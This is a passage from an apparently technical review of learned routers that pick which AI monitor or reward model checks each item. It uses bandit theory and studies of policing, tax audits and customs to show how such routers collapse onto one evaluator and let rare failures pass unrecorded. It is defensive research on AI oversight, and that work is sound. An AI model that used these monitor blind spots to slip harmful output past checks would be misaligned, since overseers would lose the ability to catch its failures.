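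The example also assumes a feature that marks the slice exactly. Real routers have to identify the slice from general features, which should take more examples. SafeRoute had few examples that only its larger monitor got right, even with just two monitors to choose between. Wu and Lu's 50,402 labelled pairs would contain about 50 examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 pairs, which is enough in this idealised case, but only about five of a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

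### Conditions for the same result with evaluators

A router would settle on one evaluator in this way only if that evaluator's average lead were larger than most of the item-specific differences the router can learn. Such a lead seems plausible when one evaluator in the pool is newer or larger than the rest. In Wu and Lu's replay, the router trained on human labels barely beat the best single reward model. It could have mostly followed the averages, or it could have often used specialists but lost about as much on some items as it gained on others.

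The training objective would also have to count every item equally, so that a rare slice carries little weight. Designers can give rare failures more weight, but Garg and Sagtani's balanced router suggests that a router with weak features may then make many more mistakes on ordinary items.

The condition least likely to carry over from query routers to evaluator routers is what the router can observe. A query router must choose before any answer exists, while an evaluator router can examine the response that needs checking. That response may show which evaluator is needed when the prompt alone would not, as with a fluent medical answer that has no sources or a program that never handles an empty input. Evaluator routers may therefore learn larger item-specific differences than query routers do.

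In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence that this is possible. They had ten language models grade summaries and answers to questions about documents, on criteria such as completeness. For each judge and criterion, they trained a model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. These models use features of the source text and the output being graded, including length, readability and topic. For each item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability.

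These changing juries agreed with human experts more than any single judge did. They also did better than fixed juries, including one of the judges with the best records. If the predictors had learned only each judge's average reliability, the system would have picked the same judges every time and should have gained little over that fixed jury. So judges' reliability on individual items is at least partly predictable.

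However, the juries had between two and nine members, so one badly chosen judge did limited damage. Li and colleagues left juries of one out of their main search, reasoning that these would duplicate the single-judge baseline. That would be true only if the system picked the same judge for every item, as a collapsed router does. In a side experiment on two tasks that included juries of one, agreement with the experts improved as the jury grew, up to somewhere between five and eight judges. A router that can call only one evaluator per item cannot get that improvement, and the experiment does not show how many different judges such a router would use.

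## What bandit exploration guarantees promise

A router that learns during use faces a bandit problem. Statisticians have proved limits on how much a well-designed rule can lose in such problems. These theorems apply to any kind of option, including evaluators, as long as their assumptions hold. But they limit only the total loss, which a router can keep small while sending nearly everything to one evaluator.

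### The concentration that theory intends

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always making the best available choice. Suppose evaluator A is right on 90 per cent of items and evaluator B on 80 per cent, and nothing about an item shows which will be right. Suppose also that the router receives feedback after each item on whether the chosen evaluator was right. Each use of B then yields 0.1 fewer correct verdicts on average than using A would, so the regret after n items is 0.1 times the number of uses of B.

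A regret bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than n, so the average loss per item shrinks towards zero. In this example, that can happen only if B's share shrinks towards zero. Without information about the items, a good bandit algorithm is therefore supposed to concentrate on the best option.

It can't do so too quickly, because it has to make sure that B really is worse. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how many trials this takes. Their bound applies to any rule that keeps regret low whatever the accuracies turn out to be. As n grows, such a rule must use B at least about

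ln n / KL(0.8, 0.9)

times, where the KL divergence measures how easily one can tell results at one accuracy from results at another:

KL(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.0444

For 100,000 items, ln n is 11.51, which gives about 259 uses of B and a regret of 26 correct verdicts. B's share is then 0.26 per cent, and the effective number of evaluators is 1.02. The formula is exact only in the limit, so 259 is a guide rather than a strict minimum. Over the next 900,000 items, B would be used only about 52 more times.

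Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a guarantee for any number of items. Their rule, UCB1, tries every option once and then picks the one with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln n / number of uses)

The second term is an uncertainty bonus like LinUCB's, and the factor ln n makes it grow slowly while an option goes unused. UCB1 therefore always comes back to a neglected option eventually. If Δ is the gap between the best option and a weaker one, the expected number of uses of the weaker option is at most

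8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 items, the bound is about 9,200 uses of B. The real number should be much lower, because UCB1 keeps the two scores roughly equal, and they are equal when B has been used about 1,700 times. Chan (2020), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, notes that rules with bounds based on the KL divergence can reach the minimum regret, but they must assume a family of reward distributions.

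### How greedy choice gets stuck

A greedy rule always picks the option with the best average so far and never explores on purpose. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the classic way it fails. Suppose the router tries A and B once each. There is an 8 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.8) that A gets its item wrong and B gets its item right. A's average is then 0, while B's stays above 0 because B already has one success, so the router uses B for ever.

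| Rule, over 100,000 items | Uses of B | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins minimum | 259 | 26 |
| UCB1, estimated | 1,700 | 170 |
| UCB1, guaranteed limit | 9,200 | 920 |
| Equal use | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Greedy choice, if stuck on B | nearly 100,000 | 10,000 |

Slivkins and colleagues use the idea of a "decoy" to explain when this can happen. A decoy is a false account of the options that the router's own results can never disprove. One decoy here is that A is right 50 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent. A greedy router that starts with this belief uses B and finds that B is right 80 per cent of the time. Prior knowledge can rule out decoys. If the designers knew that the two accuracies added up to 170 per cent, B's results would also reveal A's accuracy. For finite sets of possible accounts, Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice has sublinear regret if there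 is no decoy. If there is a decoy, greedy choice has some probability, possibly very small, of getting stuck on a worse option.

Even a carefully planned policy can stop exploring too soon. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild considered a seller who chooses between two prices and values present profits above future ones. The seller's best plan may still settle permanently on the worse price, because at some point further experiments cost more than the seller expects to gain.

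A stuck router and one that works as intended may both send more than 99 per cent of items to one evaluator, so we can't tell them apart by the shares alone. They differ in whether the number of items sent to the other evaluator keeps rising. At the Lai–Robbins rate, B's count rises from about 207 after 10,000 items to 259 after 100,000 and 311 after a million. If a greedy router gets stuck, the neglected evaluator's count stops rising.

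One early remedy is to schedule the trials in advance. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes the statistician's 1952 proposal to use the option that looks best so far, except at a sparse set of fixed times when the less-used option is tried. If those times were items 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they would make up 316 of 100,000 items. The average reward still approaches that of the best option.

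### Guarantees that take the item into account

All of these rules ignore differences between items. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* makes this point about Thompson sampling without context, which pools all queries and so converges to estimates of each model's average accuracy. For evaluators, such a rule could reach zero regret by sending every item to A, even if B were much better on some subset of items. Regret is measured against the best single evaluator, so the failures that B would have caught in that subset don't count.

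Contextual bandits have a more demanding standard, which is the best option for each item. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári proved that the regret of a close relative of LinUCB grows no faster than

d√n

apart from constants and logarithms, where d is the number of weights to learn. In 2013, Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved a bound of d√d × √n for a form of Thompson sampling with linear rewards. Both bounds are sublinear, so such a router must eventually learn to use specialists wherever the features reveal that they are better.

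The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. LASeR's router has four reward models with 4,096 weights each, so d is 16,384, and it made about 4,200 choices in its GSM8K run. Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret can't exceed 4,200 however badly the router chooses. But d√n is about 1.06 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that scale. The bound becomes informative only when n exceeds d², which is about 268 million choices. The bound covers the worst case, and LinUCB may learn much faster if the features of real prompts vary in only a few directions.

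The algorithms in the proofs also explore more than the routers do. The proof for LinUCB-type algorithms requires an uncertainty bonus whose weight grows with the number of features and the logarithm of n, while LASeR's α is constant. Without that growth, a reward model's score on a given kind of batch never rises while the router isn't using that model, so LinUCB could get stuck on its first choice in the simplified case described earlier without contradicting the theorem. Agrawal and Goyal's proof similarly widens the bell curves from which the algorithm draws its random weights, but BayesianRouter does not widen them.

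Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy rule succeeds in a linear contextual bandit without deliberate exploration if the items vary enough, because the variation forces the rule to learn all its weights. However, their proof assumes that all options share one set of weights. It doesn't cover LASeR and BayesianRouter, which keep separate weights for each reward model and so learn nothing about one model from another's results.

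### Checking the assumptions against evaluator routing

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LinUCB assumes the expected reward is a linear function of the features. Suppose B beats A on long mathematics questions and short stories, and loses by the same margin on short mathematics questions and long stories. If all four kinds are equally common, neither length nor topic alone predicts which is better. A linear score based on these two features would then rate A and B the same everywhere, and regret would grow in proportion to n.

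Real routers have thousands of features, some of which may capture such combinations. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced LinUCB with NeuralUCB, which predicts rewards with a small neural network and so doesn't assume linearity. Average training time rose from 5.9 to 10.3 hours, but average accuracy on their three reasoning datasets rose only from 76.32 to 76.83 per cent, so the linear assumption seems to have reduced accuracy very little there.

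The theorems also assume that the same option on the same kind of item always has the same expected reward. This is harder to defend when the router works during training, because the reward depends on a language model that keeps changing. A trend that affects all evaluators equally can still make a router concentrate on one. In the earlier simplified LinUCB case, with identical batches and α at 1, a router that has tried two equally good reward models ten times each, with a reward of 0.3 every time, scores both at 0.57. The language model might then improve so that either reward model would earn 0.7. If the router happens to pick A next, A's score rises to 0.60, then to 0.62, and never returns to 0.57. B's score stays at 0.57 because it reflects only the earlier, lower rewards, so the router never tries B again.

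Wu and Lu partly guard against this by subtracting the batch's average loss, which removes a trend common to all reward models. LASeR's rescaling doesn't remove that trend. On GSM8K, LASeR's rewards levelled off only after six to eight of the ten rounds, so the assumption of stable rewards was wrong for much of that run.

LASeR's features also change, because they come from the language model being trained. The same prompt has a different vector later in training, but the router's records still contain the old one. BayesianRouter avoids this problem by using a separate encoder.

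One of LASeR's side experiments suggests that such changes need not do much damage. Nguyen and colleagues trained a router on WildChat, froze it, and used it to train a fresh copy of the language model on reasoning questions. Average accuracy was 76.24 per cent, almost the same as with a router that kept learning during the run. But Exp3, which ignores the prompt, did equally well on these datasets, so accuracy on them may not depend much on which reward model the router picks.

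Finally, a regret bound applies only to the reward the router receives. If that reward is based on training loss, it favours evaluators that agree with the language model. A router with zero regret would then always pick the evaluator with the highest loss-based reward, which may not be the most accurate.

### Rules for rewards that change

Exp3 comes with a guarantee that doesn't require stable rewards. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, made no statistical assumptions about how rewards arise. With K options, Exp3 picks option k with probability

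p_k = (1 − γ) × (weight of k / sum of all weights) + γ/K

The weights grow with past rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of exploration. An option's probability never falls below γ/K, however small its weight becomes. With four evaluators and γ at 0.1, each evaluator gets at least 2.5 per cent of the items on average, whatever the items contain.

For four options and 100,000 items, Exp3 guarantees regret of at most about 1,960 when γ is set to 0.0057. Each evaluator's minimum share is then 0.14 per cent, or about 142 items, so tuning Exp3 for low regret leaves very little exploration. Regret is again measured against the best single option over the whole period.

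Exp3.S, a variant from the same work, can track the best option as it changes over time. It regularly gives every option a little extra weight so that a neglected one can recover quickly. Its regret bound increases with the number of changes.

Another approach is to discard old results. Suppose A's accuracy drops from 90 to 70 per cent halfway through the 100,000 items, while B's stays at 80. Under ordinary UCB1, A's average includes nearly 50,000 results from before the drop, and would take tens of thousands more items to fall to B's level. A version of UCB1 that counts only the latest 10,000 items would have discarded all the outdated results 10,000 items after the drop. But while both accuracies stay constant, this version would use B about 880 times in every 10,000 items, and over the full period would lose roughly five times as many correct verdicts as ordinary UCB1.

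Neither method fully solves the problem when the evaluator trains the language model. Regret compares what the chosen evaluator earned with what another would have earned in the same situation. But if the router had used the other evaluator from the start, the language model would have learned to write different responses. Low regret in this sense therefore doesn't show that training mainly with the chosen evaluator was the right policy.

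### Low regret conflicts with reliable identification

A router that keeps regret low learns little about the evaluators it rejects. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish cumulative regret, the losses during a series of trials, from simple regret, the loss from a single recommendation made afterwards. Cumulative regret matters in a trial of treatments for a severe disease because the participants are ill, whereas in testing a cosmetic cream only the quality of the final product matters.

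They prove that a rule can't be the best for both purposes. If a rule guarantees cumulative regret of order ε(n), then for any set of three or more options with distinct success rates below 100 per cent, there is an order in which

simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−D ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the options. With logarithmic regret, the right-hand side is a power of n, so the risk of a wrong recommendation can't fall faster than that. If the rule divides the trials equally, the risk falls exponentially. The risk falls more slowly under a low-regret rule because the best option sometimes has a run of bad luck. The rule then has to treat it like a bad option and give it few further trials, so the mistake takes longer to correct.

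Suppose a third evaluator, C, is right on 82 per cent of items, and A and B are right on 90 and 80 per cent as before. At the Lai–Robbins rate, a bandit algorithm would use B about 259 times and C about 391 times in 100,000 items. If A then became unavailable and a developer chose between B and C from these results, the choice would be wrong about a quarter of the time. If the algorithm had used all three evaluators equally, the choice would practically never be wrong. An algorithm with low regret collects enough data to show that B and C are worse than A, but not enough to tell reliably which of the two is better.

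This conflict matters most when there is a lot of data. Bubeck and colleagues found that for small or moderate numbers of trials, rules designed for low cumulative regret can identify the best option more reliably than trying every option equally often. Other rules are built to identify the best option. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which works in phases and performs close to the best possible level.

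### Query routers that see only the chosen model's result

*RouterWorld* offers recent evidence on learning from one result per query, though its routers choose language models rather than evaluators. In its main test, routers choose among seven models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, aiming for the fastest one that answers correctly. Routers train on every model's result for each query in the full-information version, but on the result of only one randomly picked model per query in the partial-information version.

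In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed one of the routers, BaRP, for this kind of feedback. Avenger groups similar queries and ranks the models for each group. The table shows how often the chosen model was right, and how often it was the fastest of the models that were right.

| Router | Right, full information (%) | Fastest right, full (%) | Right, partial information (%) | Fastest right, partial (%) |
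|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avenger | 45.9 | 32.4 | 89.1 | 9.1 |
| Neural network classifier | 52.0 | 38.2 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| BaRP | 76.6 | 21.5 | 88.6 | 9.7 |
| Always the largest model | 89.1 | 9.1 | 89.1 | 9.1 |

With partial information, Avenger sent every query to the largest model. This collapse made its answers more accurate but slower. *RouterWorld* explains that without the other models' results, a router can't determine whether a faster model would also have been right.

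Exploration does not prevent this kind of collapse, because the training data already came from choices made uniformly at random. The objective also changed, according to the appendix. Avenger's rankings included speed under full information but used only accuracy under partial information, because the speed measure requires every model's result. A router that relied on averages would naturally settle on the most accurate model once only accuracy counted.

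*RouterWorld* also includes tasks with many steps, such as online shopping and household chores in a simulated home. With partial information, several routers again sent everything to a single model. *RouterWorld* calls this "rational given the reward structure", arguing that the largest model plans better and so needs fewer steps. On household tasks, this model typically took 18 steps, while a model with 20 billion parameters took 50.

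The results only partly support that argument. With a pool of three models, the routers that always used the largest one completed 68.0 per cent of tasks and picked the fastest successful model 38.9 per cent of the time. Another router with the same partial information did better on both measures, at 78.5 and 57.4 per cent. With a pool of six, BaRP's scores were identical to those of always using Ministral-14B, which completed only 22.9 per cent of tasks, the lowest rate in the pool. Ministral was also by far the fastest model, so whether this collapse was rational depends on how much speed should count. A router choosing among evaluators could likewise settle on a cheap monitor that misses many failures if its reward gave too much weight to cost.

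In a third test, the routers' choices determined which results they could learn from in later rounds. Over five rounds, two ordinary supervised routers barely improved, while BaRP's speed-weighted score rose from 0.294 to 0.320, where 1 is perfect. *RouterWorld* attributes the difference to BaRP's exploration. In Wei and colleagues' design, the router samples its choices during training and earns a bonus for keeping them varied. After training, it always picks the model with the highest probability, which removes any protection that exploration provided.

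### What a regret bound guarantees about coverage

A regret bound limits the total loss over all items, so it only weakly constrains how a router handles a rare slice of them. Suppose one item in 1,000 belongs to the slice, and evaluator B is right on 90 per cent of these items while A is right on 60 per cent. A router that never uses B there loses 30 correct verdicts over 100,000 items. Even a very favourable contextual bound of exactly √n, where n is the number of items, would allow a regret of 316 over the same period. The router could ignore B on the slice for about 11 million items before it exceeded that bound. With a bound of d√n, where d is the number of weights to learn, ten weights would raise this to about 1.1 billion items.

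A separate bandit for each slice would have a stronger guarantee, if some feature marks the slice exactly. But 100,000 items contain only 100 from this slice, and UCB1's bound allows about 414 uses of the weaker evaluator over those 100, so it restricts nothing. The bound starts to rule out complete neglect of the specialist at about 570 items from the slice, or 570,000 items overall. The algorithm would probably find the specialist sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

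Exp3's minimum probability, by contrast, applies to every item and doesn't depend on the rewards. If γ is 0.1 and only one of four evaluators can catch some kind of failure, the expected coverage of that failure is at least 2.5 per cent, even if the reward signal is wrong. With γ tuned for the lowest regret bound over 100,000 items, that minimum falls to 0.14 per cent.

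## How rare failures drop out of view

Suppose one item in 1,000 contains a certain kind of failure. The router usually picks evaluator A, which catches 10 per cent of these failures, while a specialist, B, catches 90 per cent. On all other items the two are equally good. The router should send the rare items to B, but it can learn about B only from items it sends to B.

### How many trials reveal a specialist

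In the earlier example of a bandit algorithm with nearly minimal regret, the weaker of two evaluators got about 259 of 100,000 items. If B gets that many items at random, it receives an average of 0.26 rare failures, and the probability that it receives none is 0.999²⁵⁹, or 77 per cent. The full 100,000 items contain about 100 of these failures. Nearly all of them go to A, which catches about ten and misses about 90.

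A fixed share of the traffic helps slowly. If B gets 5 per cent of all items, only one item in 20,000 both contains the rare failure and goes to B. The chance that B meets at least one in n items is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ

and it reaches 95 per cent at about 60,000 items.

A single encounter with a rare failure doesn't help much if the router compares the evaluators by their overall accuracy. B's average advantage is 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.0008, or eight extra correct verdicts in 10,000 items. If an evaluator is right about 90 per cent of the time, the result on one item has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average over n items has a standard error of 0.3/√n. The standard error falls to the size of B's advantage when n is (0.3/0.0008)², or about 140,000 items.

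So even if A's accuracy were known exactly, the router would need to use B about 140,000 times before B's advantage equalled one standard error. That is still weak evidence, because chance alone produces a lead at least that large about 16 per cent of the time. If B receives 5 per cent of traffic, 140,000 uses require 2.8 million items.

### What changes if the router recognises the slice

The numbers are so large because the comparison averages each rare item with 999 others. If some feature marks the rare items exactly, the router can compare the evaluators on those items alone, where B is right 90 per cent of the time and A 10 per cent. After five trials of each, B has a 99.8 per cent chance of being ahead. If B receives 5 per cent of the traffic, it takes about 100,000 items for B to get five rare ones.

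A rough feature also helps. Suppose it picks out one item in 100, and this group includes all the rare failures. One in ten items in the group is then a failure, B's advantage there is 0.08, and that advantage equals one standard error after 14 uses of B within the group. If B gets a 5 per cent share, this takes about 28,000 items of traffic instead of 2.8 million. In general, if failures are k times as common in such a group as overall, the router needs only 1/k² as many uses of B and 1/k as much traffic.

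However, the router must have such a feature and give it enough weight. Shrinkage towards the average makes this harder for any slice with few examples. For a new kind of failure, nobody may know which feature to look for until they have found several cases.

### What averages hide in BayesianRouter's test

Real routers also overlook specialists on slices of data that are far from rare. Wu and Lu tested the router they had trained on human labels on the 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which was outside its training data. It got 87.92 per cent right, barely beating the best single model's 87.65 per cent. The results by domain were much less even.

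| Domain | Pairs | Router (%) | Best average model (%) | Best model for the domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,000 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 97.60 |
| Factuality | 957 | 84.85 | 84.33 | 84.33 |
| Mathematics | 372 | 86.83 | 81.18 | 90.05 |
| Focus (keeping to the question) | 328 | 92.07 | 95.73 | 95.73 |
| Precise instruction following | 282 | 65.60 | 68.44 | 70.92 |

Compared with the best average model, the router gained 21 pairs in mathematics, five in factuality and two in safety, but lost 12 in focus and eight in precise instruction following, for a net gain of eight. The router therefore didn't always follow the averages, but many of its departures from them were mistakes. On precise instruction following, it scored one pair below random choice.

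Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the pool, was the best on mathematics and precise instruction following. The router got 12 fewer pairs right than this model in mathematics and 15 fewer in instruction following. A router that recognised the five domains and used the best model for each would have been right on 89.6 per cent of all pairs, though the best models are known only in hindsight.

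Mathematics makes up 13 per cent of this test and precise instruction following 10 per cent. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 pairs would appear in about three of the test's pairs, and getting all three wrong would lower the overall score by 0.1 points.

The router did far better on familiar data. On 1,723 test pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the two datasets that supplied its training examples, it was right 90.31 per cent of the time, against 81.43 for the best single model. That is a lead of 8.9 points, compared with 0.3 on unfamiliar data. A larger encoder for the pairs raised the overall score on the unfamiliar data only to 88.06. A new kind of failure is unfamiliar by definition, so the smaller lead is probably the better guide to how a router would handle one.

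### SafeRoute's search for the hard items

SafeRoute's task looks easier because it has only two monitors to choose between, and about one item in 20 should go to the large one. The safety test set on which perfect routing would clearly beat either monitor alone comes from WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts and responses. The test set has 1,689 items, and perfect routing would send about 86 of them to the large monitor, some because the small monitor misses harmful content and others because it wrongly flags harmless content.

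The trained router has to find these items without the answers. Lee and colleagues measured its success at this search with an F1 score of its own:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + sent unnecessarily)

This score averaged 0.50 over six test sets and ranged from 0.35 to 0.57. It was 0.54 on WildGuardMix, so if the router missed as many items as it sent unnecessarily, it found about 47 of the 86 and missed about 39.

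The result was this low even though Lee and colleagues tried to compensate for the shortage of examples. They had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example, and they filled each training batch with roughly equal numbers of items that did and didn't need the large monitor. Adding paraphrases helped only up to a point, probably because they were not diverse enough. Rewording a known failure doesn't produce an example of a different one. Lee and colleagues also warn that the router may choose badly if its training data don't represent the range of real items.

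The router still brought the system's harm detection close to the large monitor's, with much less delay. It also found the hard items better than a simpler rule that calls the large monitor whenever the small one is uncertain, which averaged only 0.35. The small monitor's uncertainty does not indicate whether the large one would do better. On HarmBench, a test with several types of attack, both the router and the oracle called the large monitor most often for attacks that rely on persuasion, so the router had evidently learned to recognise these attacks to some extent.

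Lee and colleagues also prove that the system's average loss exceeds the oracle's by at most M√e, where e is the fraction of items on which the router chooses differently from the oracle and M measures how much the two monitors' losses differ. If the router made 78 wrong choices on WildGuardMix, as in the example above, e would be 0.046. If it also misrouted every item in a slice making up one in 1,000 items, e would rise to 0.047 and the bound would rise by about 1 per cent. A router can therefore come close to the oracle on average while misrouting every item in such a slice.

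### Failures that leave no record

Lee and colleagues could count the router's mistakes because they had a correct label and both monitors' verdicts for every item. A deployed system usually has neither. If a monitor wrongly blocks a harmless message, the user may complain or a reviewer may clear the message, but if the monitor misses a harmful one, the message goes through, usually with no record of the mistake.

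Computer scientists call this the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to an example that David Helmbold and colleagues published in 1992. In it, a learner in a packaging plant has to identify bad apples by their appearance, but finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For example, an employer learns how well applicants do the job only if it hires them.

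One-sided feedback can make a poor evaluator look perfect. Suppose A handles all 100,000 items in the earlier example and catches ten of the 100 rare failures. The records then contain only those ten, so A appears to catch every failure of this kind, and such failures appear to occur once in 10,000 items instead of once in 1,000.

If B also handled a random sample of items, it would catch an average of 4.5 of these failures per 5,000 items, while A would catch 0.5. A developer who counted confirmed catches by kind of failure could then notice the specialist after about 5,000 uses, far fewer than the 140,000 that a comparison of overall accuracy requires. But someone would have to examine the flagged items and recognise that they show the same kind of failure.

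In theory, an algorithm can learn from one-sided feedback, where it sees an item's true label only when it predicts 1, which here would mean "harmful". *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a set of candidate rules learnable under this feedback if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of items. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any set of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, with a label after every prediction, remains learnable with one-sided feedback, even if the algorithm makes no random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the theory to learners that choose the order in which they judge the items.

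These results have limited value for a router that chooses among evaluators. Like the bandit theorems, they bound only a total across all items, and a rare kind of item contributes little to that total. They also assume that tasting an item reveals the truth about it, but sending an item to another evaluator provides only a second opinion, which may also be wrong.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a close counterpart to a router. A classifier predicts whether an easy-to-run heuristic will disagree with the correct answer, and the system obtains that answer only when the classifier predicts disagreement. A wrong prediction of agreement would therefore go undetected, so the system also checks some predicted agreements at random. It keeps a separate error count for each action the heuristic can recommend, because some actions are much more common than others and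 errors on a rare action would make little difference to a single total.

Insurers face the same problem when they investigate only claims that look suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this selection can make learning inconsistent, meaning the estimates may stay wrong however much data the insurer collects.

### Evidence from policing

Research on human inspection gives an idea of how large these effects can be, but applying the results to AI evaluators is an inference.

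Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police force that sends one officer to one of two areas each day. They represented the crime records as an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The area the officer doesn't visit adds nothing to the records.

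If the two areas have the same crime rate, their long-run shares of the visits are random, with odds that depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. So the force may end up making 90 per cent of its visits to one of two identical areas, and its records will seem to justify that.

If the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, all visits in the model go to the area with 11 per cent, but only in the limit of infinite time. Ignoring random variation, if the urn starts with equal numbers of both colours, the share of the area with more crime reaches 90 per cent only after the other area's records have grown by a factor of about 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion. In practice, early luck would matter far more than the small difference in crime.

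The feedback loop runs faster when old records disappear. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each record a 1 per cent chance of being deleted after each day. Over 1,000 days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the area with the most recorded incidents. Estimated rates of drug use justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols there in one comparison and 61.0 per cent in another.

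Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and police discoveries equal weight, the patrol shares came closer to the correct values but didn't reach them. By their formula, the area that should get 56.7 per cent of patrols would get about 60 per cent. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas. User complaints could play the same role for AI monitors, but users can't complain about failures they don't notice, such as plausible but wrong medical advice.

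The urn model's main flaw is that it adds up discoveries without adjusting for how many visits produced them. Ensign and colleagues corrected this by discarding more of the discoveries from areas the police visit often, and the shares then moved towards the correct values. LinUCB and Thompson sampling don't have this flaw, because they estimate the reward per use. A developer who ranked monitors by the total failures each had caught would reproduce the flaw.

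### Evidence from tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service audits suspicious tax returns and also a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of selecting returns. Each year an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results for only those 600 a year later. It then estimated the average underpayment across all taxpayers. The researchers ran each method on 20 subsamples of the data.

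| Method | Unpaid tax found ($ million) | Average error of the estimate (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (highest predicted underpayment) | 43.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| Greedy, with about 10% random audits | 41.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Adaptive bin sampling | 41.5 | 0.4 | 31.0 |
| All random | 12.7 | 1.5 | 14.7 |

Adaptive bin sampling sorts the returns into groups by predicted risk and audits the riskier groups more often. It then weights each result by how likely that return was to be chosen.

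Greedy selection found the most tax, although its lead over the two mixed methods was within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the returns varied so much that greedy selection explored a lot by accident. But it gave a distorted picture of the returns it did not select, and this could not be detected from the amount of tax it found. A router that receives rewards only for the evaluators it chooses could similarly do well while misjudging the others.

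Adaptive bin sampling was accurate on average, but its individual runs varied widely. The typical error, which combines the average error with the variation between runs, was about 31 per cent for adaptive bin sampling, 19 per cent for greedy selection and 10 per cent for greedy selection with a small number of random audits. The last method did best by this measure, but it lacks the guarantee of an unbiased estimate that US agencies often need.

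However, the overall average can be accurate even if audits miss rare kinds of evasion. With 60 random audits a year, a form of evasion that appears on one return in 1,000 would turn up about once every 17 years.

### Evidence from customs checks

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, used import records from three African countries whose officers had inspected nearly all goods, so they could simulate a customs office that inspects only 10 per cent of goods and count the fraud that office would miss. Each week, an algorithm chose the goods to inspect and then learned only from those inspections. The table shows the extra revenue the algorithm secured as a percentage of what a perfect choice of goods would have secured.

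| Country | Goods with fraud (%) | Most suspicious goods only | One inspection in ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| N | 4.1 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| T | 8.2 | 15.6 | 56.7 |

In country T, making a tenth of the inspections random more than tripled the revenue. The random inspections covered only 1 per cent of all goods and could themselves have brought in only about 1 per cent of the revenue, so nearly all the gain came from what the algorithm learned. Trade in country T had changed considerably. From 2017, for example, one group of goods came mainly from a different country. In countries M and N, the random inspections made little difference.

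Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, added a fourth country, C, and an algorithm that adjusts the amount of exploration as trade patterns change. They also analysed goods from new importers separately. In country T, inspecting only the most suspicious goods secured 1.1 per cent of the possible revenue from new importers, while adaptive exploration secured 13.2 per cent. Random inspections would have secured roughly 10 per cent, so inspecting only the most suspicious goods in effect meant avoiding new importers. In country C, the figures were 34.6 per cent without exploration and 39.5 per cent with adaptive exploration.

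In countries M and N, Mai and colleagues got the best results without exploration, by always inspecting the most suspicious goods. In country N, this secured 74 per cent of the possible revenue over the whole period, compared with 71 per cent for adaptive exploration. The slight benefit of exploration that Kim and colleagues found in these two countries may therefore depend on the prediction method, which differed between the studies.

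A developer who has people review only flagged items, and then retrains the monitors or the router on the results, is in much the same position as these customs offices. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, country T seems the closer parallel. But fraud there was about 80 times as common as a failure that occurs once in 1,000 items. Country T recorded about 16,000 imports a week and its random inspections covered about 160 of them, so a type of fraud that affected one import in 1,000 would have turned up in those inspections about once every six weeks.

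## What load-balancing losses fix and what they leave broken

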